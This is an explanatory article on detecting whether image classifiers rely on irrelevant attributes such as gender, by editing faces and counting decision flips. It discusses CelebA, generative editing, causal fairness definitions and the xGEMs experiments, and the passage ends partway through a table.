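# Testing whether a classifier relies on an irrelevant attribute by changing the attribute and counting decision flips

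## What it means for a classifier to rely on an irrelevant attribute

A classifier is a computer program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives it one of a fixed set of labels. Developers usually build one by collecting labelled examples, called the training data, and running an automatic procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. This match doesn't show how the program reaches its answers. A classifier relies on an irrelevant attribute when something that should have no bearing on the answer, such as a person's gender when the question is hair colour, helps to decide it.

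Suppose a classifier must tell black hair from blond, and in its training photographs 95 of every 100 blond people are women and 80 of every 100 black-haired people are men. For 100 people of each hair colour, a rule that ignored hair and answered "blond" for every woman and "black" for every man would be right 175 times out of 200, or 87.5%. A classifier that uses hair when the lighting is good, and makeup or a beard when it isn't, can score higher still. Developers usually check a classifier on photographs they kept out of training, but if those come from the same collection, most of the blond people in them are also women, and the shortcut works just as well. In *xGEMs*, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on only black-haired men and blond women, and it still labelled about 92% of the validation photographs correctly.

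The classifier here should predict hair colour, the target label, and gender is the attribute under test. The classifier relies on gender if changing only the traces of gender in the photograph would change its decision. The definition refers to traces because the classifier receives only pixels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which also pairs hair with gender, points out that reading gender from a face means weighing many simpler features, none of which has to be exclusive to one gender. A classifier might therefore respond to lipstick and nothing else about a woman's face. In *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) treat gender, age and ethnicity as immutable, meaning that a person cannot change them. Lipstick and hair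 length are only correlated with gender, and evidence that a classifier uses one such feature is not evidence that it uses the others.

The link between blond hair and being a woman is a standard example of a spurious correlation. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, gives the statistical definition, in which two things go together by coincidence or because some outside factor affects both. Machine-learning researchers often use the term more loosely. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a misleading rule of thumb that works on most training examples and fails on some others.

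### The CelebA photographs

Much of the research on this question uses one collection of faces, CelebA. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, assembled about 200,000 pictures of some ten thousand celebrities. A professional labelling company then marked each picture for 40 attributes, every one of them a yes or a no: blond hair, black hair, smiling, male, young, attractive and so on. The standard training portion holds 162,770 pictures, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) gives the count for each combination of hair and gender:

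| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

About one woman in four is blond, compared with one man in fifty. Of the 19,962 pictures in the test set, 180 are of blond men. A classifier that labeled every woman correctly and every man "not blond" would be wrong about every blond man and still have 99.1% accuracy.

Real classifiers are less extreme. The standard image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained was right on 94.8% of test pictures overall, but on only 41.1% in the worst of the four groups. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, report 95.5% and 44.6% for the same kind of network, so results from ordinary training have changed little in seven years. The network of Sagawa and colleagues got 99.9% of its training pictures right even in its worst group, and the weakness appeared only when someone split new pictures by gender. A gap between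 overall and worst-group accuracy is a reason to suspect that a network relies on gender, though it can also do badly on a small group because it had few examples to learn from.

CelebA's hair-colour labels are unreliable. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label the same 1,000 pictures. They disagreed on blond hair for 101 pictures and on black hair for 232, but on "male" for only 23. Among 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA, the original blond-hair labels differ in 112. *SpurLens* (2025) also found many pictures whose hair colour people could not determine. When hair colour is borderline, an edit that accidentally lightens the hair a little may change a classifier's answer, and a tester could mistake this for an effect of gender.

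A worse possibility is that the company's labellers called the same shade blond on a woman and brown on a man. If so, gender does help to predict the label, and a classifier that uses it is copying the labellers accurately. The published description of the labelling is one sentence long, too short to rule this out. *Attention IoU* (2025), which compares the parts of the picture that a network uses for different labels, suggests that some hidden factor links the blond label to the male one. Biased labelling is consistent with that finding, but so are other explanations.

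Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* that the "male" label also treats gender as one of two values that anyone can see at a glance, and that celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression. In CelebA experiments, "gender" is a labeller's judgment of a celebrity's photograph.

### Scores, thresholds and access

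Many classifiers compute a score, often between 0 and 1, and compare it with a decision threshold to assign a label. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.52 for "blond" gives the label "blond" and a score of 0.48 does not. A decision flip is a change in the label when a tester alters the input, and the flip rate is the share of inputs that flip after a specified change. A drop from 0.52 to 0.48 therefore counts as a flip, but a much larger drop from 0.99 to 0.55 does not. Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so Denton and colleagues counted each direction separately.

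A tester's options depend on their access to the classifier. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls access "black-box" when a tester can design inputs and see the outputs, "white-box" when the tester has full access to the model's internals, and "grey-box" when it falls in between. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor should get at least the outputs, because examining them works for any kind of model and measures how the system behaves in practice.

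The gradient is the most useful thing that white-box access adds here. For each number in the input, it gives the direction and rate at which the score would move if that number changed slightly. A tester can use gradients to steer an input towards a different decision, rather than trying edits and seeing how the output changes. The term "black-box" does not always mean that the tester sees only outputs. In *xGEMs*, Joshi and colleagues use it for models whose workings are hard to understand, but their procedure uses the classifier's gradients at each step, so a tester with only the outputs could not follow it as written.

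### How a program edits a face

Testers can't photograph the same person as the other gender with everything else unchanged, so they edit the picture instead. They usually do this with a generative model, a program that produces realistic inputs from a short list of numbers called a latent code. Denton and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on CelebA. Its generator turns a code of 128 numbers into a face image 128 pixels square. A second network, the discriminator, learned to distinguish generated faces from photographs, while training adjusted the generator's parameters to make its faces harder to distinguish.

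A direction through the whole list of numbers in a code can correspond to an attribute such as heavy makeup, even though no single number has an agreed meaning. To find the makeup direction, Denton and colleagues first trained an encoder, which estimates the code for a given picture. They collected codes for 800 photographs with the makeup label and 800 without it, fitted a flat boundary between the two sets, and took the direction at right angles to that boundary. Adding some of this direction to a code gives a similar face with more makeup, and subtracting it takes makeup away. Newer methods also change a code and then turn it back into a picture, but they mostly use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) uses large pretrained generators of this general family, without retraining them for the task, and edits pictures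 at up to 1024 by 1024 pixels.

The generator also learned from photographs, so editing one attribute tends to change others that were correlated with it in the training data. Researchers call this entanglement. When Denton and colleagues moved along the makeup direction, the edit sometimes added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows that when an earlier method aged women's faces, it left dark patches on some of their chins, because age and beards are correlated among the men in CelebA.

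Edits can also fail without the tester noticing. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), the method suppressed attempts to add beards to women, a rare combination in CelebA, and kept the original features. A tester who never looked at the pictures would see no flips and conclude that the classifier ignores beards, even though no beard had been added. The test therefore needs an attribute checker, a person or a second classifier that reports whether the attribute is present in the edited picture.

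### Two ways to run the test

Imagine a photograph of a woman with blond hair, which the hair-colour classifier labels correctly.

In an attribute-change test, the tester edits the photograph so that the face looks like a man's, changes the blond hair as little as possible, and runs the classifier on the result. If the answer is now "black", changing the signs of gender was enough to flip the decision on this face, provided the edit did not change the hair. Denton and colleagues ran this kind of test on a smile classifier, varying features such as makeup and apparent age and checking by eye that the mouth's expression stayed the same. The test needs only two classifier outputs per face, but the tester has to suspect an attribute before testing it.

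A decision-change test starts with the same photograph and searches for a small edit that makes the classifier predict "black", without specifying anything about gender. In *xGEMs*, an encoder turns the photograph into a latent code. The search then changes the code in small steps that move the classifier's output closer to "black", while a penalty keeps the picture close to the original, and it stops when the label switches. If the final picture shows the same woman with black hair, the search switched the label by changing her hair. If it shows a man, the search changed gender along the way, which suggests that the classifier may rely on gender.

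The search has to go through a generator because applying gradients directly to pixels tends to produce a faint pattern, invisible to people, that flips the label without changing the hair or the face. Even with a generator, the classifier's raw gradients can be erratic. Zeid and Bender therefore train a smoother model to imitate the classifier and take the gradients from that model instead, so the test depends on this substitute as well as the generator.

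Both tests examine the hair-colour classifier, even though the decision-change test counts changes in gender. Every successful search flips the hair-colour classifier's decision by design, so the tester counts how many of the resulting faces have changed gender, using a gender classifier as the attribute checker. If the checker predicts gender partly from hair colour, it may label a face as male whenever the hair turns black, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the hair-colour classifier relies on gender. Joshi and colleagues tried to prevent this by adjusting their checker until its error rates were about the same for black-haired and blond people. A researcher testing whether a gender classifier relies on hair colour can use the same two classifiers with their roles exchanged, so it helps to check which one a paper is examining.

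The generator is a third possible source of error. If it learned from CelebA that dark hair goes with men, it may turn a blond woman into a black-haired man even when the classifier responds to hair alone. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes how, for a CelebA blond-hair classifier, fast methods that produce only one edit per face often change hair colour and gender together. The paper's own method changes one component at a time. When ranking the features a classifier uses, it counts a flip only if the real classifier changed its answer and the intended component demonstrably changed. This stricter standard seems right, though it still depends on each component representing what its name suggests.

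### Deciding what is irrelevant

Even when the edits are perfect, whether a high flip rate is a problem depends on the task. A classifier for smiling should react strongly to edits to the shape of the mouth, but Denton and colleagues note that the same reaction to hair colour would point to an undesirable bias. The flip rate can be the same in both cases, so the tester has to judge which attributes are relevant to smiling.

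Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers to find out why researchers object to a correlation. A paper could give several reasons. The most common, in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not hold on new data. In addition, 104 papers called it irrelevant to the task, 80 pointed to harm, and 53 objected that a human would not use it. Only 12 used the causal definition of a spurious correlation from statistics.

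For the hair-colour classifier, some of these objections can apply without the others. If it only classifies photographs with CelebA's mix of people, gender remains a useful clue and the objection about new data has little force. Someone who thinks gender has no place in a judgement about hair will still object, and whether the classifier harms anyone depends on how people use its labels.

Even relevance is hard to define. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph of an angler holding up a tench, from a collection where the picture's only possible label is "tench". The fish is the only part relevant to that label, but this depends more on which labels are available than on what is in the picture. Relevance is also hard to judge when classifying hair colour. If a hat covers someone's hair, eyebrow colour is decent evidence of hair colour, and few people would mind a classifier using it. Lipstick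 is also evidence in CelebA, because far more women than men are blond, but most people would mind a classifier using it. An attribute-change test could produce the same flip rate for eyebrow colour and lipstick.

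## What a decision flip proves in theory

Once trained, most classifiers give the same photograph the same label every time. If a tester edits the photograph and the label changes, the edit caused the change. Social scientists rarely get proof this direct. They see each person under only one condition, so they estimate averages over many people, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024). A tester can run both versions of the photograph and see the effect on that one face. It is much harder to say what the edit changed, and whether "gender" is the right name for it.

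### Flips and average changes

Write s(x) for the score that a classifier computes for a photograph x, and ŷ(x) for the label it assigns after comparing the score with the threshold. A tester takes n photographs, makes the same kind of edit to each, and writes xᵢ′ for the edited version of photograph xᵢ. Then:

flip rate = (number of photographs with ŷ(xᵢ′) ≠ ŷ(xᵢ)) ÷ n

signed average change = (sum of s(xᵢ′) − s(xᵢ) over all photographs) ÷ n

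In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) call the flip rate "counterfactual disparity" when the edit changes a sensitive attribute such as sex. Denton and colleagues call the signed average "score sensitivity". They compare two generated pictures, one with the edit and one without, so any distortion the generator adds to both doesn't count as an effect of the edit.

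The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose three classifiers each process 100 photographs before and after an edit:

| Classifier | Scores before and after the edit | Signed average change | Flip rate, threshold 0.5 | Flip rate, threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all go from 0.51 to 0.49 | −0.02 | 100% | 0% |
| B | all go from 0.95 to 0.55 | −0.40 | 0% | 100% |
| C | half go from 0.30 to 0.70, half from 0.70 to 0.30 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

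Classifier B responds twenty times as strongly as A, yet none of its labels flip until someone raises the threshold to 0.6. A flip rate therefore depends on the classifier, its threshold and the particular set of photographs. If people act only on the labels, the flip rate measures how often the edit would have made a difference. A tester also needs the scores to find out how strongly the classifier responds.

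Classifier C's average change is zero because its increases and decreases cancel. Label flips can also partly cancel. If 30% of photographs flip from no to yes and 25% flip from yes to no, the flip rate is 55%, but the share of yes labels rises by only 5 percentage points.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) objects to fairness rules based on averages because such a rule would accept a system in which an attribute strongly disadvantaged half the population and strongly favoured the other half. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2025) requires the expected prediction to stay the same when the attribute changes and the input's other features are held fixed. Opposite flips can cancel in this average too, if inputs that share those features still differ in some way. The paper contrasts its requirement with a stricter one from earlier work,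 under which the prediction itself must stay the same with probability one.

### Changing the person or changing the input

Suppose a car insurer's form asks for the customer's race and the colour of the car. A tester could change the race on the form and leave the colour alone. But if the customer had belonged to another race all along, they might have bought a different car, and the colour on the form would be different too. Kusner and colleagues built their definition of counterfactual fairness on this question about the person. In their insurance example, the arrows stand for causes:

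race (A) → red car (X) ← aggressive driving (U) → accidents (Y)

Suppose people of one race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to have accidents. Aggressive drivers also prefer red cars, and they have more accidents. An insurer can see a driver's race and car but not their aggressiveness, so a red car is a sign partly of dangerous driving and partly of race.

A causal model turns each arrow into an equation. In the simplest version, taken from the paper's supplement, X = A + U. Here A is 1 for the group that prefers red cars and 0 for everyone else, and X can stand for how red the car is. Take a customer with A = 1 and X = 3. Calculating what would have happened takes three steps:

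1. Work out the hidden factor from the evidence. Since 3 = 1 + U, this customer's U is 2. (Kusner and colleagues call this step abduction.)
2. Set A to 0 and leave U at 2. (Action.)
3. Recalculate everything that depends on A. The car's redness becomes 0 + 2 = 2, and the insurer's formula gives a new price. (Prediction.)

When the evidence doesn't fix U exactly, the first step gives a range of values with probabilities, so the definition compares probabilities. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every prediction y and every alternative value a′,

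P(Ŷ(A←a) = y, given X = x and A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y, given X = x and A = a)

where Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction after steps two and three. Both sides concern the same person, with the same evidence about them.

An insurer could charge according to the car alone, or subtract the part of the car's redness that comes from race. For the customer above, the prices are:

| Pricing rule | Actual price | Price after editing only the race entry | Price if the person had been of the other race |
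|---|---|---|---|
| Price = X | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Price = X − A | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Charging by the car alone passes the test of editing the form because the rule doesn't use the race entry, but it charges this customer more because of race. Subtracting A from X fails that test but is counterfactually fair, because X − A is U, the aggressiveness that matters for accidents. A flip after an edit to the input therefore proves that the classifier responds to what the tester edited. Neither a flip nor the absence of one shows whether the classifier is fair in Kusner's sense.

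Answering the question about the person requires a causal model, and Kusner and colleagues concede that nobody can fully check one, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. They apply their method to records of 21,790 American law students, assuming that a hidden variable, knowledge, affects grades and test scores along with race and sex. A predictor that left out race and sex still changed its predictions when the model changed a student's race. A predictor that used race and sex looked fair with respect to sex only because sex had almost no effect on grades and scores in the fitted model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that before anyone writes the equations, someone must choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one.

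With photographs, the question about the person becomes almost impossible to answer. Someone who had grown up as the other sex might have different hair, clothes and makeup, and might have posed differently. Testers who edit faces mostly change only the picture and ignore that history. Jung and colleagues keep some of the causal definition. Their edit should change sex and whatever sex causes, and preserve everything else. They assume that sex does not cause hair length, so the edit should not change hair length.

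### Immutable and correlated attributes

Joshi and colleagues warn in their 2019 paper that a model for choosing medical treatments might rely on gender even for a condition where gender makes no difference. They call this "strictly different" from relying on an immutable variable, which is confusing because their own list of immutable variables includes gender. They probably mean that the cases differ in how the attribute came to affect the decision. A model can use an immutable variable openly, as their model of infant deaths among twins uses the child's sex and birth month. In the treatment example, the model learns a link between gender and the outcome that comes from a quirk of the training data. They add that such a quirk need not involve an immutable variable.

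A tester wants to know whether a classifier responds to the signs of sex or to something merely correlated with sex in the data. For example, two models could be tested on photographs of 500 women, 80% of whom have long hair, and 500 men, 10% of whom do. The hair model outputs "yes" for long hair and ignores the face. The face model ignores hair and outputs "yes" when the face is similar enough to a typical woman's, with the threshold set so that it accepts 80% of the women and 10% of the men. Both models accept 400 women and 50 men, so their acceptance rates for women and men differ by 70 percentage points.

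Now make every long-haired person's hair short and every short-haired person's hair long. The hair model flips all 1,000 decisions and the face model flips none. For the opposite test, leave the hair alone and give each woman the facial features of a randomly chosen man, and each man those of a randomly chosen woman. The hair model now flips nothing. The face model should flip about 740 decisions:

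| | Yes before | Flip from yes to no | Flip from no to yes | Yes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 women | 400 | 360 | 10 | 50 |
| 500 men | 50 | 10 | 360 | 400 |

The face model relies entirely on signs of sex, but its flip rate is only 74% because some women already fell below its threshold and some men above it. The total number of yes decisions stays at 450, so a tester who looked only at the average change across everyone would find no effect.

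Changing one feature at a time can also miss features the model relies on. Suppose a model accepts anyone with long hair or a typically female face. A woman with both is still accepted if the tester only shortens her hair or only changes her face, but is rejected if the tester does both. On a test set of such women, testing each feature separately would give flip rates of zero, even though the model uses nothing but these two features.

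Jung and colleagues found that real networks can swap one feature for another. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA and tested them with edits to sex and, separately, to hair length:

| Training | Flip rate after editing sex | Flip rate after editing hair length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 15.3% |
| Trained to treat a face and its sex-edited version alike | 2.5% | 20.4% |
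| Also trained to imitate an ordinary network's average response to the two versions | 4.4% | 10.9% |

The training that nearly eliminated flips from sex edits made the network more sensitive to hair length. Jung and colleagues suggest that sex and hair length both work as shortcuts, and that a network relies more on one when training blocks the other. The two columns come from different edits to different sets of pictures, so comparing them doesn't show which feature matters more to a given network. The changes within each column are better evidence. Someone who ran only the sex edits would have concluded that the second network had mostly stopped using anything connected with sex. Jung and colleagues also prove a theorem on how a leftover feature like hair length can keep error rates unequal between groups.

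### Proxies and resolving variables

Whether the hair model is a problem depends partly on what it is for. Few people would object to the 70-point gap if the model picks photographs for a shampoo advertisement, but most would if it shortlists applicants for an office job. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) gives names to these two ways of judging the same causal path from sex through hair length to the decision.

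A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. One example is graduate admission at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap vanished within departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Someone who accepts the choice of department as a resolving variable would object only to effects of sex that reach the decision in other ways.

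A proxy is something that the attribute influences but that we think should not affect the decision, such as a name or visible features. According to Kilbertus and colleagues, a sceptic objects to every path from the attribute to the decision unless a resolving variable blocks it, whereas someone with the "benevolent viewpoint" accepts every path unless it runs through a proxy. Hair length would be a resolving variable for the shampoo advertisement and a proxy for the office job, but the flip rate would be 100% in both cases.

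Their test for proxy discrimination is close to an attribute-change test. A predictor R passes if its outputs have the same distribution whichever value someone imposes on the proxy P:

P(R, setting P to p) = P(R, setting P to p′)

The hair model fails the rule because imposing long hair gives everyone a yes and imposing short hair gives everyone a no. But the rule compares distributions, so flips in opposite directions can cancel out. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) therefore classifies the rule as a measure of discrimination against groups, and counterfactual fairness as a measure for individuals.

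The rule also includes the proxy's effects on other features, so its result can differ from that of editing the input alone. Suppose raising P by 1 raises another feature X by 2, and the predictor is R = X − 2P. If P rises by 1 in the world, the increase in X cancels the change in −2P, so R stays the same and there is no proxy discrimination under the rule. A tester who raises only the P entry in a finished record by 1 will see R fall by 2. Kilbertus and colleagues' method creates this kind of cancellation deliberately, using the proxy in the predictor to remove the proxy's influence.

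Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that observed data alone cannot always show whether a predictor has unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two causal graphs that can produce exactly the same data, although the best possible predictor has unresolved discrimination in only one of them. Even a complete record of every feature would not distinguish these graphs, whereas in the long-hair example, recording hair length alongside the decisions would be enough to tell the two models apart. The data match exactly only if effects cancel precisely. That would be a strange coincidence in nature, but they argue that it can easily arise in predictors that people design.

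A tester who can run the classifier on altered inputs avoids part of this problem. They can change the input and observe the decision as often as needed, instead of inferring the effect from records. But this doesn't test how a person's attributes affect the input. For example, editing photographs can't show whether someone's sex caused their hair to be long.

### The objection that sex and race cannot be switched

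In a 2020 decision on employment discrimination, the US Supreme Court described its test of causation as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Some philosophers and legal scholars think this is impossible for sex or race, because neither is one thing. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that measuring a "treatment effect of race" on otherwise identical people is the wrong approach. Kohler-Hausmann writes that calling an act discrimination already judges it, so a causal effect can't establish that an act is discrimination. In her view, establishing this requires an account of the social meanings that make up the category and a moral theory of how to treat people fairly given those meanings.

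Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the objection to causal diagrams like the ones above. Such diagrams assume modularity, meaning that one arrow could be changed without changing the others. They compare sex with being Catholic. It makes little sense to ask what effect being Catholic has apart from belief in the resurrection, Sunday Mass and the Pope, because these are part of what Catholicism is. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. In the Berkeley case, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. If a diagram draws that association as a separate effect of sex, which a researcher can hold fixed, the variable it labels "sex" leaves out part of what sex means.

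The most common reply is to stop claiming to change anyone's sex or race and to study perceptions of the trait instead. Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose this in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, and Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, dates the cause to the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Experiments with job applications fit this description. In a well-known one, which Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, researchers randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names to résumés, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, although nobody's race had changed. Kusner and colleagues defend their own use of race as a cause partly in this way, treating a randomised name as an intervention on one aspect of race. Others reject the objection outright. Marcellesi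 (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, argues that nobody can explain racial discrimination without assuming that race is a cause.

The reply applies even better to classifiers than to employers. A classifier receives only the photograph, so the relevant moment is when the photograph arrives, and anything that happened to the person earlier can affect the decision only through the image. A tester can edit a jawline or a beard without claiming to have changed the person. Denton and colleagues edited only observable features of this kind and declined to edit gender.

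In their 2024 article, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that perceptions of race can't be neatly separated from other perceptions either. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black, and more likely to classify someone as white when that person wore high-status clothes. An employer or prosecutor who perceives race may therefore perceive everything else in the file differently, so the effect of perceived race with everything else held the same is not well defined. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman waving a stick, sometimes with a pointy hat and warts on her nose. If the hat makes viewers see a witch casting a spell, they haven't seen the same action as viewers who were shown the woman without it. The anthropologist could measure only the effect of hats and warts,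 but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that this "is just a different study".

An attribute-change test on a classifier measures the effect of changing particular features, such as jaws or beards, so its result stays valid even if sex can't be switched on its own. The worry about perception has a counterpart in classifiers, because a network may respond differently to the same shade of hair on different faces. The flip rate includes such interactions, since the tester runs the whole network, but it can't show how much of the result is due to the face and how much to the hair.

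This reply requires someone to decide which cues count as cues of sex, and the classifier's output can't settle that. Jung and colleagues had GPT-4o help compile 20 visual features, then chose nine with advice from fairness specialists, including facial hair, the jawline, the brow ridge and the hairline. They added makeup to the list because their editing program tended to remove it when making women look like men. Mossé and colleagues would call such a list part of an alignment, an explicit statement of which lower-level features make up the higher-level category. They compare it to colour. If a bird pecks at crimson and scarlet objects alike, "it pecks at red things" is a good summary of the cause. By the same reasoning, if adding a beard flips 30% of a classifier's decisions and changing the jaw flips 1%, there is no single effect of looking male, and the tester should report the two numbers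 separately.

In the long-hair example, the flip rate for sex depends on the list. If the list contains only facial features, the hair model's flip rate is zero. Someone who thinks long hair is part of looking like a woman would also give every woman short hair and every man long hair. That would flip the decisions for the 400 women who originally had long hair and the 450 men who originally had short hair, raising the flip rate to 85%.

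## Experiments in which the bias was built in on purpose

For most classifiers, nobody knows whether they really rely on an attribute such as gender, so they cannot be used to check whether a test for that reliance is accurate. Researchers therefore try a new test on a classifier they have deliberately biased, usually by training it on photographs in which the irrelevant attribute always occurs with the label. A good test should show heavy reliance in that classifier and little or none in one without the bias. The earliest experiment of this kind did not include a classifier without the bias, so its results are hard to interpret.

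### Changing the hair and checking the gender

In *xGEMs*, Joshi and colleagues ran a decision-change test on two hair-colour classifiers. They edited faces with a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder and a generator trained together, in this case on CelebA without hair or gender labels.

Write x* for the original photograph, G for the generator, f for the hair-colour classifier and t for the hair colour that f does not currently predict. The search looks for a code z that minimises

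L(x*, G(z)) + λ × ℓ(f(G(z)), t)

L measures how much the new face differs from the original, ℓ measures how far the classifier is from predicting t, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The search starts from the photograph's code and moves z in small steps that lower this total, until the label switches. (The paper's printed algorithm has a plus sign in this step, which would raise the total.) The attribute checker then judges the final face.

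Nothing in the formula mentions gender. If aᵢ is the labelled gender of person i and g(x̃ᵢ) is the checker's verdict on the edited face, the classifier counts as confounded by gender when

(number of faces with g(x̃ᵢ) ≠ aᵢ) ÷ (number of faces) > δ

The left side is the confounding metric. Joshi and colleagues never choose a value for the threshold δ, so their rule can't be used to judge either classifier. The metric can still show which classifier changes gender more often.

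### Requirements for the attribute checker

The ideal checker would judge gender perfectly and ignore hair. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a regulator might supply one, but they had none, so they used an ordinary network. They required its accuracy to exceed some level well above one half. They also required it to make each kind of mistake at the same rate for black-haired and blond people, a fairness condition called equalized odds.

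Their gender network was already very accurate, but it failed the second condition until they adjusted it:

| | Men labelled as women | Women labelled as men |
|---|---|---|
| Black hair, before adjustment | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Blond hair, before adjustment | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Either hair colour, after adjustment | 1.8% | 0.3% |

The paper reports false positives and false negatives without saying which gender is "positive", but its accuracy figures are consistent only if "positive" means male. The adjustment equalised the rates by making the checker worse on black-haired men and blond women, without improving it for anyone. The adjustment is probably still worthwhile, since the errors remain small.

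A bigger worry is that these error rates were measured on real photographs, whereas the checker judges faces generated by a VAE, which tend to be blurry. When Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) ran the xGEMs search on classifiers for smiling and youth in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, a face-recognition program did not match a single edited face to the original person. A checker that is 99% accurate on photographs could be much less accurate on pictures like these.

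### What happened to gender

Both hair-colour classifiers were networks of the same design, and neither saw brown-haired people in training. One learned from all of CelebA's black-haired and blond training faces, where most blond people are women. The other learned from black-haired men and blond women only. Joshi and colleagues tested both on the same validation photographs:

| | Ordinary training data | Black-haired men and blond women only |
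|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.33% | 91.55% |
| Gender changed, all faces | 17.04% | 43.23% |
| Gender changed, black-haired men | 45.50% | 77.16% |
| Gender changed, black-haired women | 1.59% | 0.45% |
| Gender changed, blond women | 4.84% | 50.24% |
| Gender changed, blond men | 14.32% | 14.75% |

Gender changes increased where the built-in bias predicts they should. If a classifier has seen only blond women and black-haired men, making a black-haired man look like a woman can change its prediction to "blond", and making a blond woman look like a man can change it to "black". Gender changes rose by 32 percentage points for black-haired men and 45 for blond women. The search almost never changed the gender of black-haired women, because they already have the gender that goes with "blond". For blond men, the results hardly differed between the two classifiers.

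Since the generator, the checker and the test photographs were the same, the extra 26 points overall must come from the classifiers. The experiment used only one network of each kind, and the biased one was trained on fewer photographs, but chance or a smaller training set would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The experiment is good evidence that the metric responds to a strong bias. The size of the gap is less informative because it depends on the mix of faces. If the four groups counted equally, the totals would be 16.6% and 35.7%, a gap of about 19 points.

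### The missing zero point

The ordinary classifier's 17% is much harder to interpret. The classifier may use gender, because its training data also linked blond hair to women. But the VAE learned from the same collection, so entanglement could also have changed gender along with the hair. Either explanation would account for why, in the left-hand column, 45.5% of black-haired men changed gender, compared with 1.6% of black-haired women. The checker's known errors are too small to explain the 45.5%, unless the checker does far worse on generated faces.

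The paper doesn't report two measurements that would have helped. A third classifier, trained on equal numbers of all four groups, would have shown how often gender changes when the training data don't link it to hair. Running the checker on each face after encoding and decoding, but before any search, would have shown how often the VAE changes gender by itself.

In 2019, Joshi and colleagues published the same numbers again to demonstrate REVISE, an algorithm designed mainly to tell people what they could change to get a better decision, for example after a bank refuses them credit. The second paper's stated aim is to diagnose whether a gender classifier is confounded by hair colour, but both of the classifiers it compares predict hair colour, and the gender classifier serves only as the checker. The experiment therefore tests whether hair-colour classifiers rely on gender, which is the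 reverse of the stated aim.

A figure caption in the 2018 paper and an appendix in the 2019 paper swap the names of the two classifiers. In the main text and tables of both papers, the classifier with skewed data scored 43%.

A discrepancy in the formula could matter more. In the 2018 paper λ multiplies the term for the classifier's decision, and in the 2019 paper it multiplies the term that keeps the face close to the original. Both papers give λ = 0.01 for the face experiment, so the 2019 formula penalizes changes to the face much less. A weaker penalty lets the search move further from the original face, which gives it more chances to change the gender. Someone repeating the experiment might therefore get quite different percentages depending on which formula they used.

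### Smiling and gender

Singla and colleagues supplied the missing comparison, using smiles instead of hair. They trained one smile classifier on photographs in which all the smiling people were men, and another on photographs in which gender was evenly distributed. Their method, Progressive Exaggeration, trains a generator instead of searching separately for each face. The generator takes a photograph and a requested change in the classifier's score, and produces a face that should change the score by that amount. Increasing the requested change step by step produces a series of faces that, for example, smile more and more. Training the generator requires the classifier's gradients as well as its scores.

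Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, repeated the experiment with their own method, DiVE, and with xGEM+, which is the xGEMs search with a better autoencoder. The first three columns of numbers show how often the edited face changed gender:

| Classifier and edit | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE | Accuracy gap between men and women |
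|---|---|---|---|---|
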